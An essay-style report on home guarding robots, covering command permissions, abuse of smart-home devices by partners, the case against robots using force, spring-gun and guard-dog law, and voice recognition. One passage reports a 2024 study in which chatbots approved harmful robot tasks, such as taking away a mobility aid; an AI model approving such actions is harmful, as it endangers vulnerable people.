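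The comparison also depends on what the robot can do. Refusing a guest's stop command does little harm if the robot only films, but it could lead to a broken arm or a death if the robot has hold of them. Obeying an intruder's stop command does less harm if the camera and the alarm keep working. So for a robot strong enough to injure someone, a ratio of 15 looks too high to justify the check. The answer is less clear for a camera on wheels, though the check would achieve little because the robot couldn't hold an intruder back.

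For stand-down, the break-even ratio falls to 4.7. A guest has no authority to vouch for strangers, so refusing a guest's order isn't a mistake, and only the 4.45 blocked calls from enrolled people count against the check (assuming for simplicity that everyone enrolled is an operator). An operator whom the robot wrongly refuses can try again or use a phone, while an intruder whom it wrongly obeys can walk around the house without the robot following him. The second mistake is plausibly more than five times as bad.

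### Splitting the permissions

One compromise is to require different proof for different commands. Anyone may halt the robot, but detection, recording and alarms keep running after a halt. Only an operator may tell it to stand down, and a face or voice match is enough proof. Disarming and restarting need stronger proof, such as a PIN in addition to the match.

Restarting the robot should be restricted, as disarming is, although anyone can usually arm an ordinary alarm. Someone who has halted a moving robot may be injured or still within its reach. A PIN doesn't guarantee that the person restarting the robot has checked for this, but it does stop a passing child or a stray voice command from restarting it.

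Residents shouldn't say the PIN aloud. He and colleagues point out that saying a password to a voice assistant is often insecure, and an intruder in the next room could hear it. A keypad or a registered phone would be better. The 2025 draft of *Alarm systems* doesn't allow an app to be the only way to perform an alarm's mandatory functions. A robot maker would be wise to follow that rule, since a resident who runs out of the bedroom may leave the phone behind. The draft also mentions codes that expire after a set time or a set number of uses. A family could give the cleaner a code that disarms the robot only on Tuesday mornings.

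The robot should log every halt and notify the operators, as in optimistic access control. Nobody, including the owner, should be able to delete the log. This isn't a demanding requirement, since NSI lists a minimum of 250 stored events for a grade 2 alarm, and the memory must last 30 days after a power failure.

If the guest meets the robot on the way to the bathroom and shouts "stop", it halts without checking who she is. This assumes that the spoken command takes effect, which is a separate problem when an AI model controls the robot. The robot keeps filming, sends a notice to both operators and starts a 30-second warning. One operator wakes, comes into the hall and tells the robot that she is a guest. The robot recognises him and stands down, which cancels the outside call. It doesn't move again until he enters the PIN. The worst likely outcome is that both operators sleep through the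 warning and the robot makes a false call for help. Under the strict version, the robot would have ignored the guest 95% of the time.

An intruder who shouts "stop" triggers the same halt, notice and warning. If he then tells the robot to stand down, he has a 5% chance of success under the assumptions above, or a higher one if he has brought a spoof. To disarm the robot, he also needs the PIN, and a lockout limits his guesses. If the stand-down fails and nobody cancels the warning, the robot calls for help after 30 seconds.

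### What the split leaves unsolved

A halted robot can't stop an intruder from putting it in a cupboard, throwing a coat over it or carrying it out of range of the home network, possibly before the 30 seconds are up. The intruder may also get the household's data. Borenstein and Miller note that a thief could take information from a robot's storage, and Astro keeps its face data on the device.

Alarm makers face a milder form of this problem when a burglar pulls a sensor off the wall. Kane and Tate report that wireless detectors in grades 2 to 4 must detect removal from their mounting. A robot has no mounting, but it could treat being lifted as tampering and call for help without waiting for the delay. Residents would then set off the alarm whenever they lifted the robot off a rug, unless they stood it down first. Sending video out of the house as soon as the robot halts would also help,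 as long as the connection held.

Keeping the decisions out of the robot would be safer still. The draft of *Alarm systems* distinguishes a reader that passes a fingerprint to the control panel from one that authenticates the user itself. Someone who breaks open the first kind can't change the state of the alarm. A guarding robot could work the same way, with a panel in a locked cupboard that holds the face data and the PIN and raises the alarm if it loses contact with the robot. An intruder who stole the robot would then be unable to disarm the house. However, the household would have to buy and install a second device, and a dropped wireless connection would look much like a theft.

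The split also does not protect a resident when an attacker forces them to enter the PIN, the situation for which alarm makers offer duress signals. It also does not help when the attacker is an operator.

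## The view that the owner's authority must have limits

Identifying the person who gave an order doesn't show whether they mean well. Researchers who study domestic abuse and technology therefore argue that designers shouldn't assume a correctly identified user is harmless.

On this view, an operator may use a guarding robot to protect the house but not to control the people who live there. The robot would reject some orders from every operator, and would carry out others only if the rest of the household knew or consented. A maker could combine these limits with strict identity checks.

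### Abusers who don't need to hack anything

In *A Stalker's Paradise*, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018) studied how abusers use technology against their partners. In New York they held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Few of the attacks they heard about needed much technical skill. Many of the abusers were what the researchers call UI-bound (user interface-bound) adversaries, who logged in normally and did the harm with ordinary menus and buttons.

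The abuser often owned the device. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought their victims' devices, and 27 described abusers who controlled their victims' accounts, often through a family phone plan. One survivor's phone company refused to change the details on her number because it was in her husband's name.

Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared a password while the relationship was good, to show that their partner could trust them. Some abusers later used security measures meant for strangers to lock the victim out. They changed the password, or set up two-factor authentication so that the login code went to their own phone.

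These figures are counts of people who raised a subject in conversation, so they don't show how common each tactic is. All 39 survivors were women, and only one said she still lived with the abuser.

In *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) treat partners, parents, children, carers and friends as one class of attacker. These attackers often live with the victim, know a great deal about them and have some authority over them. They may also believe they are protecting the victim.

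Ordinary security works poorly against attackers who live with the victim. One woman unlocked her husband's phone by placing his hand on the fingerprint reader while he slept. Schneier recalls opening a combination padlock at home as a child by trying the numbers. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, which may be too many for a burglar with a few minutes but not for a child with a free afternoon. Locking a robot's keypad after several wrong codes would prevent guessing, but it wouldn't stop a husband who has watched his wife enter the code.

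Security researchers had largely missed this problem. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. The analyses considered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 types of threat, but almost never a domestic abuser. That has begun to change. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) lists stalking and intimate partner abuse among the crimes it covers.

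Some companies have tried to turn this research into design rules. IBM's *Design Principles to Combat Domestic Abuse* (2020) aims to make products resistant to coercive control, a pattern of behaviour meant to make someone afraid and obedient. It builds on *Coercive Control Resistant Design* (2019), a guide by Burne James, Franklin and colleagues at IBM. IBM asks makers to recruit diverse design teams, give users real choices about privacy, and collect and share only the data a product needs. It also asks them to make products easy to use, so that an abuser can't exploit being the only person at home who understands them, and to combat gaslighting, which means manipulating someone into doubting their own memory. The proposals are sensible, but IBM reports no trial of whether they reduce abuse.

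### From doorbells to robots

One of IBM's examples is a connected doorbell, which is sold for safety but can alert an abuser as soon as his partner tries to leave. A guarding robot could send the same alert and also follow her to the door. The robot also carries the sensors that abusers already use. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that abuse through smart-home devices relies heavily on audio and video surveillance. It also cites another team that found more than 2,000 different devices on sale that could be used to spy on a partner, many advertised for that purpose.

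At least one abuser has reportedly used a large moving machine in this way. KUOW's *domestic abusers are weaponizing apps and in home devices* describes an Australian woman whose ex-boyfriend could allegedly stop her Land Rover and control its windows through phone apps. According to Levy and Schneier, he had the car's registration information because he had helped her buy it.

Research on robots themselves mostly tries to anticipate abuse. In 2024, Katie Winkle, who studies human-robot interaction, and the criminologist Natasha Mulvihill presented a typology of how robots might be used for coercive control. The University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm* describes the typology as "horizon-scanning". *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls misuse of a robot's intended capabilities the most immediate threat from people who mean harm. That assessment of risk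 seems plausible given what abusers do with phones, but it is not a count of cases.

Much of the evidence, including the New York sample, comes from survivors who have left their abusers, while a guarding robot would live with people who haven't. For Refuge's *Women with Disabilities Chapter* (2025), a researcher at the British domestic abuse charity interviewed 15 women aged 19 to 56 in June and July 2024. All of them had left the abuser and were living somewhere safe, and the researcher made sure that their devices were secure. This is a responsible way to do such research, but it leaves out people still living with an abuser. There are larger samples, but they concern technology in general. For example, Brookfield (2024) surveyed 141 women for a doctoral thesis, *Technology-Facilitated Domestic Abuse in the UK*.

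Employees may also be at risk. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) builds a threat model of AI-driven smart-home devices from the perceptions of domestic workers in the UK. A cleaner has little power to object to a robot following her from room to room if its owner is her employer.

### Turning the robot on someone, or standing it down

An abusive operator could have the robot follow his wife, stand in a doorway, frighten her or film her. He might not have to give an unusual order. If he deletes her from the list of enrolled people in the app, the robot classes her as a stranger and, as part of its ordinary guarding, follows her and sends him an alert whenever she goes into the hall. If she complains, he can blame the face recognition, then enrol her again before anyone checks.

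He could also stand the robot down, or disarm it, and then attack her. In that case the harm comes from what the robot doesn't do. She may be no worse off than in a house without a robot, unless she was relying on it.

A remedy for one of these dangers can make the other worse. A camera that no operator can switch off would help protect against an abuser who disarms the robot, but if he controls the account, he can also use that camera to spy on his victim.

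Makers could try to build a robot that refuses suspicious orders on its own judgement, but fixed rules are much simpler.

### Orders that nobody may give

The simplest fixed rule is that no command may direct force at a person. The rule changes little at present, because the home robots sold for security can hardly use force. It would have to cover remote driving as well as spoken commands, or an owner could use a headset to drive the robot into using force against someone.

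The rule is too narrow, though, because an abuser can trap somebody with a robot that never touches her. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested whether four chatbots available in December 2023 would approve 31 harmful tasks for a robot. Every chatbot rated at least one task as acceptable, and the only task that all four accepted was taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. Those chatbots are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The task is still a good test of the rule, because a robot could take a woman's wheelchair and leave her stranded without using any force on her.

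A better rule would also forbid the robot to block anyone's way out or take away things they need. A burglar could then walk past the robot with a laptop, but most households would probably accept that in return for a robot that can't shut them in.

IBM also recommends a local override for remotely activated functions. On a guarding robot, this would let anyone in the room end a remote session, as people near an Astro can normally cancel a live view. Astro doesn't let them do so in Away mode, and a guarding robot would have to drop that exception. A burglar could use the override to cut off the owner's view, but the robot could keep recording and sending alerts.

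### More than one administrator

IBM observes that one person often manages a device that the whole family uses, and suggests joint control. The manager isn't always someone the others chose. Levy and Schneier cite a study in which people who installed smart-home systems often didn't consult the rest of the household, because they didn't see the others as equal decision-makers.

Joint control could let either adult act alone or require both to agree. Both versions cause problems:

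| Action | If either adult can act alone | If both adults must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm the robot | An abuser can disarm it before an attack | Someone alone at home can't silence a false alarm |
| Delete an operator | An abuser can delete his partner | A victim can't delete an abuser who has moved out |
| Add an operator | An abuser can add a friend who will help him | A victim can't add her sister for protection |
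| Start a remote live view | An abuser can watch his partner from work | Neither can check on a burglary if the other doesn't answer |

A maker would have to choose a rule for each action. Either adult probably has to be able to disarm the robot alone, with a notice sent to both, because a household that needs two people to silence a siren will soon unplug the robot. Choosing a rule for deleting an operator is harder, because a rule that stops a husband from deleting his wife while they live together also stops her from deleting him after he leaves.

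An abuser can also defeat joint control during setup by registering a second account in his wife's name and keeping the password. The maker could require each adult to enrol in person with their own phone, but some abusers own their partner's phone, and others would demand the password.

### Logs and notices

IBM's remedy for gaslighting is to make it obvious who did what and when. If everyone at home received a notice whenever an operator deleted somebody's face from the robot, a husband couldn't secretly make it treat his wife as a stranger. Levy and Schneier describe a similar idea, the "access trail", and give the example of Norway, where anyone can look up another person's salary but that person can see who looked.

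The robot's log must also be protected from deletion by an abuser. Nine survivors in the New York study said their abusers had found and deleted their evidence of the abuse. One had kept a journal of what was happening on her device. Her abuser told her that the device needed an update, forced her to give him the password and deleted the journal. A log that no operator can delete would prevent this if the maker also keeps a copy outside the robot.

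Logs have drawbacks, though. An abuser may not care who finds out, as Malkin and colleagues recognised. A jealous partner can also use a log to track when another resident came home and who was with them. It would be safer to record commands and changes to settings but not where residents go. Levy and Schneier praise a similar compromise in an app for supervising teenage drivers. Parents can see which city the car is in but not its exact position, and they can use the app for only 100 hours in total.

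Notices can endanger a victim who tries to protect herself. Levy and Schneier call this the "blank slate" problem. If she visibly cuts off an abuser's access, he learns that she no longer trusts him and may become more violent. They criticise Apple's iPhone software for notifying one person in a chat when the other stops sharing their location. The NZ Herald, reporting on the work of IBM's Lesley Nuttall, also warned that blocking an abuser can escalate the abuse.

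A robot maker could reduce this risk by having the robot tell everyone when somebody gains power over others, for example by adding an operator or starting a live view, but stay silent when somebody withdraws their own data. The abuser might still notice that the pictures had stopped. For spyware on phones, Freed and colleagues suggest future tools that would keep reporting harmless data. On a robot, that might mean a live view that always shows an empty hallway. This could protect a victim, but the maker would have to deceive a customer without knowing for certain which partner is the abuser.

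### A call for help that no operator can disable

Some abusers take or destroy phones so that their victims can't call the police. One survivor told Freed and colleagues that in a single day her abuser took the house phone, the mobile and the iPad. A robot with its own emergency button would give victims another way to call, and its size would make it harder to take than a phone.

The emergency call has to be separate from the automatic intruder alarm. If operators can cancel that alarm by standing the robot down, so can an attacker who is an operator. Only the people who answer the emergency call should be able to end it. The call must also go to somebody outside the house, because the account holder might be the attacker.

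The abuser can still unplug the router, shut the robot in a cupboard or smash it. At least eight survivors in the New York study said their abusers had destroyed their devices. A mobile connection would keep the robot online without the router, but the abuser could cancel it if he paid for it. A case worker in the same study described abusers controlling their victims' phones by threatening to cancel the service. The maker could avoid this by including the connection in the robot's price.

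The main drawback for everyone else is false calls, especially from children who like pressing buttons. Another problem is that some victims don't want to call the police. A lawyer told Freed and colleagues about a client who put up with harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger. A choice of contacts, such as a friend or a helpline, would help someone like her.

Robots might also help survivors after they leave. Morris, Williams and Jelen (2025) held a three-session design workshop with eight people from a domestic abuse shelter to explore how social robots could help survivors with the painful process of disclosing abuse to get housing or health care. A home robot would be a poor choice for this if the abuser held its account.

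### When somebody leaves

If the victim moves out, the robot may still store her face and voice data and video of her in an account she doesn't control. She should be able to delete all of this from outside the house without an operator's permission. But if she deletes her face data while she still lives there, the robot will start treating her as a stranger. The maker could solve this by letting her choose when the deletion takes effect.

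If the abuser moves out and keeps the account, he still has a camera on wheels in her home. She needs to be able to end his access without his consent, perhaps with a physical reset that wipes the robot and disconnects every account. An abuser who still lives there could use the same reset against her, and a burglar could use it to erase the robot's record of the break-in. Delaying the reset by several days would stop the burglar, but the abuser who moved out would keep his access in the meantime. Switching the robot off until the reset takes effect may be her best option, although it would leave her without a guard robot when she may need it most.

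Levy and Schneier recommend designing for break-ups in advance. When Facebook users change their relationship status to show a separation, the site asks whether they want to limit what their ex-partner can see. A robot's app could ask each operator from time to time whether everyone on the list still lives there. The question should appear on the operator's own phone, because showing it on the robot's screen could start a fight.

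### Duress signals

A duress signal is a code or phrase that lets a resident appear to obey an attacker while silently calling for help. For example, an intruder might threaten a resident with a knife and make her disarm the robot. She types 4822 instead of her usual 4821, the robot announces that it has disarmed, and a silent message goes to a monitoring centre.

This could work against a burglar, who can't tell the two codes apart. But an abusive partner has probably read the manual, and may see the message in the shared account. *SecureWhispers* notes that abusers often have access to shared devices and accounts, and to the victim's own phone, which makes it very hard for the victim to send anything unnoticed.

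Freed and colleagues discuss a related idea, software that opens harmless files with one password and sensitive files with another. They are unsure whether abusers would find the software itself suspicious. They also think victims would struggle to use it, especially under the pressure of being forced to hand over a password.

If every robot came with a duress code, having one wouldn't look suspicious, but an abuser might demand both codes. Each resident would need to set their own in private, and the robot couldn't record its use in a log that the abuser can read. Freed and colleagues suggest a restricted portal where professionals could help victims turn on extra login monitoring outside the normal menus. A robot maker could offer duress codes through a similar portal.

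False alarms are another difficulty, because a tired resident can type the duress code by mistake. If a household disarms the robot four times a day and enters the duress code by accident once in 10,000 attempts, it would send a false signal about once every seven years, which most families could tolerate. But 100,000 such households would send 14,600 false signals a year. If they also sent 100 genuine ones, fewer than 1 in 100 signals would be real.

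These numbers are invented, and a monitoring centre's real figures could be much better or worse. But when an ordinary alarm goes off, the centre can ring the house to check. After a duress signal, that call could give the victim away, so the centre would have to send someone on very weak evidence. A duress code that looks nothing like the normal one would be entered by mistake less often, but would be harder to remember under threat.

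Duress signals also help only when the attacker needs the victim to enter a code. An abusive operator can disarm the robot himself.

### The owner's right to control the robot

Levy and Schneier argue that makers must protect anyone whose privacy their devices put at greater risk, even if that person isn't the customer. They accept that some monitoring within families is necessary, for example of young children, and they don't ask designers to put threats from relatives ahead of every other goal. People who have paid thousands of dollars for a robot may feel entitled to use it as they like, and they may have good reasons for wanting full control. But in the New York study, legal ownership often gave the abuser his power, so ownership alone can't settle who should control the robot.

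The property argument is strongest when an order affects only the robot. An owner who sells the robot or leaves it switched off probably had no duty to provide a guard in the first place. The maker couldn't prevent this anyway, because the owner can always take out the battery, so no design can fully protect a victim from an abuser who disables the robot before attacking her. The argument is much weaker when the owner uses the robot on someone else. Owning a robot doesn't entitle him to block his wife's bedroom door with it, any more than owning a car entitles him to block a neighbour's driveway.

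Limits that depend on consent are harder to apply when a resident has dementia. Levy and Schneier describe this problem for cameras in nursing homes, where the power to consent usually passes to the relative who wants the camera. A robot maker that relied on a relative's consent would have the same problem and need some limits that no relative could waive.

### New levers for an abuser

Shared control can also give power to the wrong person. A woman might buy a guarding robot because she is afraid of a former partner, and she may need full control of it. If she later lives with a man who becomes violent, a rule that every adult gets a permanent account would give him access to her cameras. He might also pose as the victim and persuade the maker to remove her account.

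An abuser can also reach a former partner through their children. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which abusers kept some access to the survivor after separating by giving devices to the children they shared. An abuser could use a child's robot account in the same way, and the other parent might not be legally free to delete it.

This objection is strong against joint administration, which gives the same powers to more people. It is much weaker against a ban on blocking people's way out, which gives nobody a new power. A log that no one can delete also gives an abuser little to exploit, provided that it records only commands and settings. Because a maker will rarely know which partner is the abuser, it should first deny the most dangerous powers to every operator, then share only those that somebody in the household needs.

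## The view that home guarding robots should never use force

People who hold this view want the robot to watch, warn and call for help, and never to use force on anyone. Many of a guarding robot's errors are dangerous only if it can use force. If a robot that can't grab anyone mistakes a resident for a burglar, it will give a loud warning but won't break the resident's wrist. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, took a similar position on robots in general in *Responsible Robotics Act* (2024), its fact sheet on a proposed state law. It wanted people to use robots only to help others and never to hurt them.

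Ruling out force also makes it easier to decide who may stop the robot, because a robot that only films does little harm if it obeys a burglar's command to stop or misses a guest's.

In the earlier illustration, a robot wrongly challenged residents about 1,800 times in ten years. Suppose one dangerous intruder also came in that time. If the robot used force on everyone it failed to recognise, it would use force on residents about 1,800 times and on the intruder once. A warning and a chance to enter a code might resolve 99% of the mistakes, leaving about 18. Force would then be justified only if it did at least 18 times as much good against the intruder as it did harm in an average mistake.

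Saving a life could easily be worth more than 18 bruises, so this sum doesn't rule out mild force. But the robot would use the same grip on intruders and on people it mistakes for intruders. A grip gentle enough to leave a misidentified teenager with only a bruise probably won't hold a grown man who fights back, and one strong enough to hold him could badly injure the teenager.

### Spring guns

Courts dealt with automatic force against intruders long before robots existed. One example is the spring gun, a firearm rigged to go off when somebody opens a door or trips over a wire. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019), a law-journal column, compares security robots with the spring gun in a well-known Iowa case.

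In 1967 Edward and Bertha Briney were tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse Bertha had inherited. They tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and when he opened the bedroom door the gun blew away much of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to larceny and was fined $50. He also sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $30,000.

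In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award. It approved the trial judge's instruction that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that kills or causes great bodily injury, even against a trespasser who is breaking the law. A spring gun could be justified only against someone who was committing a violent or capital felony or endangering human life. The court also quoted the *Restatement of Torts*, a standard legal text, which says that owners can't use a mechanical device to do what they couldn't lawfully do in person.

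This rule would count heavily against a robot that crippled a burglar to save a television, but it doesn't ban all force. The court said it wasn't deciding how people may defend their homes and families, and the Brineys lived several miles from the farmhouse. A guarding robot often works in a house where people are asleep, and an intruder may endanger them. If the owner could lawfully hold the intruder down, the rule about mechanical devices doesn't obviously forbid the owner's robot to do it.

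However, the owner's right to use serious force depends on what the intruder is doing, and a face recogniser doesn't measure that. It can show that a face matches nobody on the list, but that is true of both a murderer and a paramedic. A spring gun can't tell people apart, and in an older Virginia case that the Supreme Court of Iowa listed, one killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop.

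Justice Larson dissented, partly because he thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure intruders or only to frighten them off. The owner of a robot that gripped somebody too hard would probably make the same argument.

Iowa has since made spring guns a crime. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) prohibits setting one "in any place", or setting any other trap that a person is meant to spring and that can cause serious injury. It makes no exception for an occupied home. It is less clear whether a guarding robot counts as a trap, because a trap stays in place until somebody sets it off and a robot may go looking for people.

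### The English exception for homes at night

English law treats homes more leniently. Section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861* makes it an offence to set a spring gun, a man trap or any other "engine" that is "calculated" to kill or seriously injure people, with intent to harm a trespasser or anyone else who touches it. But the section exempts devices set inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise to protect the house, which is where and when a household is most likely to want a guarding robot.

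In *Cockburn, R v* (2008), the Court of Appeal traced the offence to the years after the Napoleonic Wars, when landowners set traps for hungry people who trespassed to find food. Parliament banned the practice in 1827. Nigel Cockburn had hung two steel plates, studded with about 20 four-inch nails, so that they swung down when somebody opened his shed door. They hit an army officer who was there on a lawful investigation, and a nail went into the forearm he had put in front of his face.

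Cockburn argued that his device wasn't an engine, because only gravity moved it. He relied on a 1964 case, *Munks*, in which a man had wired a French window to give his wife an electric shock if she tried to get into the house. The court there had decided that an engine must be a mechanical contrivance, which the wires were not. The judges in *Cockburn* held that the falling spikes were mechanical enough and dismissed the appeal.

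A robot with motors and arms is clearly mechanical, but a prosecutor might struggle to show that a machine built to fold laundry was "calculated" to cause grievous harm just because its owner had also put it on guard. Intent could be easier to prove, since the Court of Appeal accepted that a defendant need only have recognised the risk of death or grievous injury. An owner who had read a warning about the robot's grip might meet that test.

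The night-time exemption applies only to the section of the law that contains it, so an owner whose robot maimed someone at 3 am could still face other charges or a lawsuit. It is also a poor guide to what a robot should do, because it dates from a time when households couldn't send live video to anyone, and its wording doesn't distinguish between a burglar and a daughter coming home late.

### Guard dogs need a handler

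A guard dog resembles a guarding robot more closely than a spring gun does, because it moves around, chooses whom to approach and may obey an order to stop. Britain's *Guard Dogs Act 1975* allows people to use one only if a handler who can control the dog is on the premises and keeps it under control at all times, or if the dog is secured so that it can't roam freely. There must also be a warning notice at every entrance.

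These rules do not legally apply to home robots. The Act is about dogs, and its definition of premises excludes dwelling-houses and the land attached to them, so a family can keep a guard dog at home without following the rules.

The handler rule is still a useful model for a robot that can use force. A maker could have the robot lock itself to its charging dock, or switch its arms off, unless an operator is in the house and ready to stop it. An owner in another city with a phone wouldn't qualify, because the Act requires the handler to be present. An owner who is asleep presumably wouldn't qualify either, so the robot couldn't use force for most of the night. Requiring a handler also doesn't protect a resident if the handler is the attacker.

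The Act supports closely supervising a robot's use of force more than banning it completely. The case for a ban is that few households could supervise a robot as closely as the Act requires a handler to supervise a guard dog at a warehouse.

### What robot makers have promised

In October 2022 six robotics organisations pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, or the software for them, and not to support others who did. They were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, reprinted the letter and explained that it followed several viral videos of people arming commercial robots, some of which showed guns strapped to legged robots. Some of the robots in the videos came from companies that signed.

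The signatories also promised to review their customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that would make weapons harder to add. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, but didn't object to technologies that governments already use for defence and law enforcement.

The pledge is voluntary, and it covers the weapons people add to a robot more than what the robot can do unarmed. A humanoid that pinned a guest to the floor with its hands would arguably not break it. None of the home robot makers described earlier, such as Amazon, Enabot and 1X, was among the six.

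The letter hasn't ended the trade in armed robots. *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, notes that people in the United States are selling robots with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs. But some of the industry has kept pressing for legislation. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reported that a Boston Dynamics lawyer and representatives of two industry bodies testified for the bill in July 2025.

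### The Massachusetts bill

The Massachusetts House's version of that bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would come close to writing the no-force view into law. It covers any device that can move and that works at a distance from its operator, acting on commands or sensor data, which would include Astro and NEO.

The bill would make it a crime to make, sell, possess or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. Weapons include chemical irritants and projectiles as well as guns, so a household couldn't fit its robot with pepper spray. A first offence would bring at least 18 months in custody.

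A separate clause would forbid anyone to use a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass a person, or physically restrain or try to restrain someone. The maximum penalty for a first offence would be two and a half years in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. The clause would cover using an unarmed robot to hold down a burglar. The bill exempts the military, some police work and certain research, but not householders, although a court might still hear an ordinary self-defence argument. The bill doesn't define restraint, so it is unclear whether a robot that stands in a doorway would count.

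The harassment ban could help someone whose partner uses the robot against her, and she could sue him as well as report him. That help depends on her being able to reach a court, though, and the ban wouldn't stop the robot while he was using it against her.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, according to Mintz. The Massachusetts General Court's status page for *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) still listed it with a Senate committee on 16 July, about two weeks before the formal session was due to end. As of early October 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the bill had become law.

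California's legislature unanimously passed such a bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict the police too much. His objection had little to do with homes. New York legislators have proposed similar rules.

### When help comes too late

The best argument against the no-force view is that a robot that only watches and records can't stop an attack. An intruder who has reached a bedroom can kill somebody in under a minute, and the police will rarely arrive that quickly. In Britain they may not come at all if the household has already used up its allowance of three false calls.

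In that minute, a robot can turn on the lights, wake the family, tell them which room the intruder is in and shout that the cameras are recording, all without touching anyone. Some burglars would leave, though a man who has come to hurt a particular person might not. The residents keep whatever right they have to defend themselves, because the no-force view restricts only the robot.

People who want more than this could fit an active deterrent, meaning a device that acts on the intruder's body or senses. The flamethrower robots already on sale are a terrible choice for a house, since they could burn it down with the family inside. Pepper spray or a dazzling light is a more serious option, since either might stop an attacker without breaking bones. That would partly avoid the need for a grip that is both gentle and strong. But spray spreads through a room, so even a robot that identified everyone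 correctly could harm the person it was defending.

A maker could reduce mistakes by having a remote guard look through the camera and approve each use of the deterrent. A guard with photographs of the family would probably notice most times when the robot had cornered a resident. But the check would take time, and speed was the reason for adding the deterrent. It would also need a working connection, and the guard may not know which of two people fighting in a dark hallway started it. The guard's approval still seems worth the delay if the deterrent could injure someone.

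### Injuries from an unarmed robot

A ban on force doesn't make a heavy robot harmless. A resident running from a fire can trip over it in the dark or find it parked in the only doorway. If a robot of NEO's size, 168 cm and 30 kg, topples over with its centre of mass about halfway up, it releases roughly 250 joules:

30 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.84 m ≈ 247 J

That is about the energy of a 5 kg weight falling from five metres. A person underneath would absorb only part of it, and NEO's soft body should help, but the impact could still hurt a toddler badly. A humanoid may also fall when it loses power, so even switching it off carries some risk.

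A small camera on wheels has no way to grab anyone, so its maker can credibly promise that, by design, no recognition error can cause an injury. A humanoid that can carry laundry baskets has motors strong enough to hurt people, and it relies on its control software and any remote operator to prevent that. Its maker can't credibly make the same promise without also limiting the strength and speed of its arms.

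A maker who accepts the no-force view would have to add rules about movement. The robot should keep its distance from everyone, stay out of doorways and off the stairs when people are about, and move no faster for a stranger than for a resident. With the last rule, failing to recognise someone wouldn't make the robot's movements any more dangerous.

Even a robot that never touches anyone can lead to violence by calling the police. If it reports the cleaner as a burglar, officers may arrive expecting a criminal, and in some countries they will be armed. The robot's report should therefore give only what it has observed, such as "unrecognised person in the kitchen, no weapon visible", and a human should look at the video before anyone sends officers. A ban on force also doesn't stop an abusive partner from using the robot to stalk someone.

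## How well robots can recognise household members

The earlier illustrations assumed that a robot fails to recognise 1% or 5% of the people it should know. Voice recognition on a real guard robot did much worse. For *RoboVox* (2024), Mohammadamini, Matrouf and colleagues recorded 78 people talking to a French security robot from one to three metres away. A recogniser with an error rate of 1.12% on a standard test had an error rate of about 16% on speech recorded through the robot's outer microphones.

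The robot was A.I.Mergence's E4, which is 35 cm wide. The company says the robot can tell known people from unknown ones and sends security staff an alert and live pictures when it meets an intruder. A.I.Mergence sells it for business premises, but a home guarding robot would do nearly the same job.

### How a robot recognises a voice

Speaker verification means deciding whether a voice belongs to a particular enrolled person. It is separate from speech recognition, which identifies the words, so a robot can recognise the word "stop" without knowing who said it.

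Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Team HYU ASML ROBOVOX SP Cup 2024 System Description*, describe the usual steps for recognising a speaker. First, the person enrols by speaking several sentences. Software measures how much energy each recording has in 96 frequency bands and how that changes over time. A neural network then reduces each recording's measurements to 256 numbers, called an embedding. Choi and colleagues trained their networks on 1.4 million recordings of 8,687 speakers, so that embeddings are more similar for recordings of the same person than for recordings of different people. The system stores the average of the person's embeddings as their voiceprint, *e*.

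When somebody speaks to the robot, the same network turns the new recording into an embedding, *t*. The robot then calculates how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity = (*e* · *t*) / (|*e*| |*t*|)

A score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The robot accepts the speaker if the score is above the threshold.

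Suppose a woman scores 0.7 when she talks to the robot in a quiet room and 0.5 when she calls to it across a noisy kitchen, while her sister scores 0.55. No threshold will accept the woman in both places and reject her sister, because the sister's score falls between the woman's two scores. At 0.6, the robot rejects the sister but also rejects the woman in the kitchen. At 0.45, it accepts the woman in both places but also accepts her sister.

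Researchers often summarise a recogniser by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. A maker can instead choose a threshold that strongly favours keeping strangers out. In 2021, for example, the voice-recognition company ID R&D claimed 0.01% false accepts with 5% false rejects for unlocking devices, according to Biometric Update's *Third-party test shows ID R&D leap forward in voice biometrics accuracy*.

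### Offices and homes need different thresholds

The best threshold depends on who the robot is likely to meet and how serious each mistake is. Mohammadamini and colleagues scored recognisers under two sets of assumptions. For daytime, they assumed that 80% of voices belong to the right person and that a false accept is 20 times as serious as a false reject. For night, they assumed that only 1% do and that a false accept is 10 times as serious.

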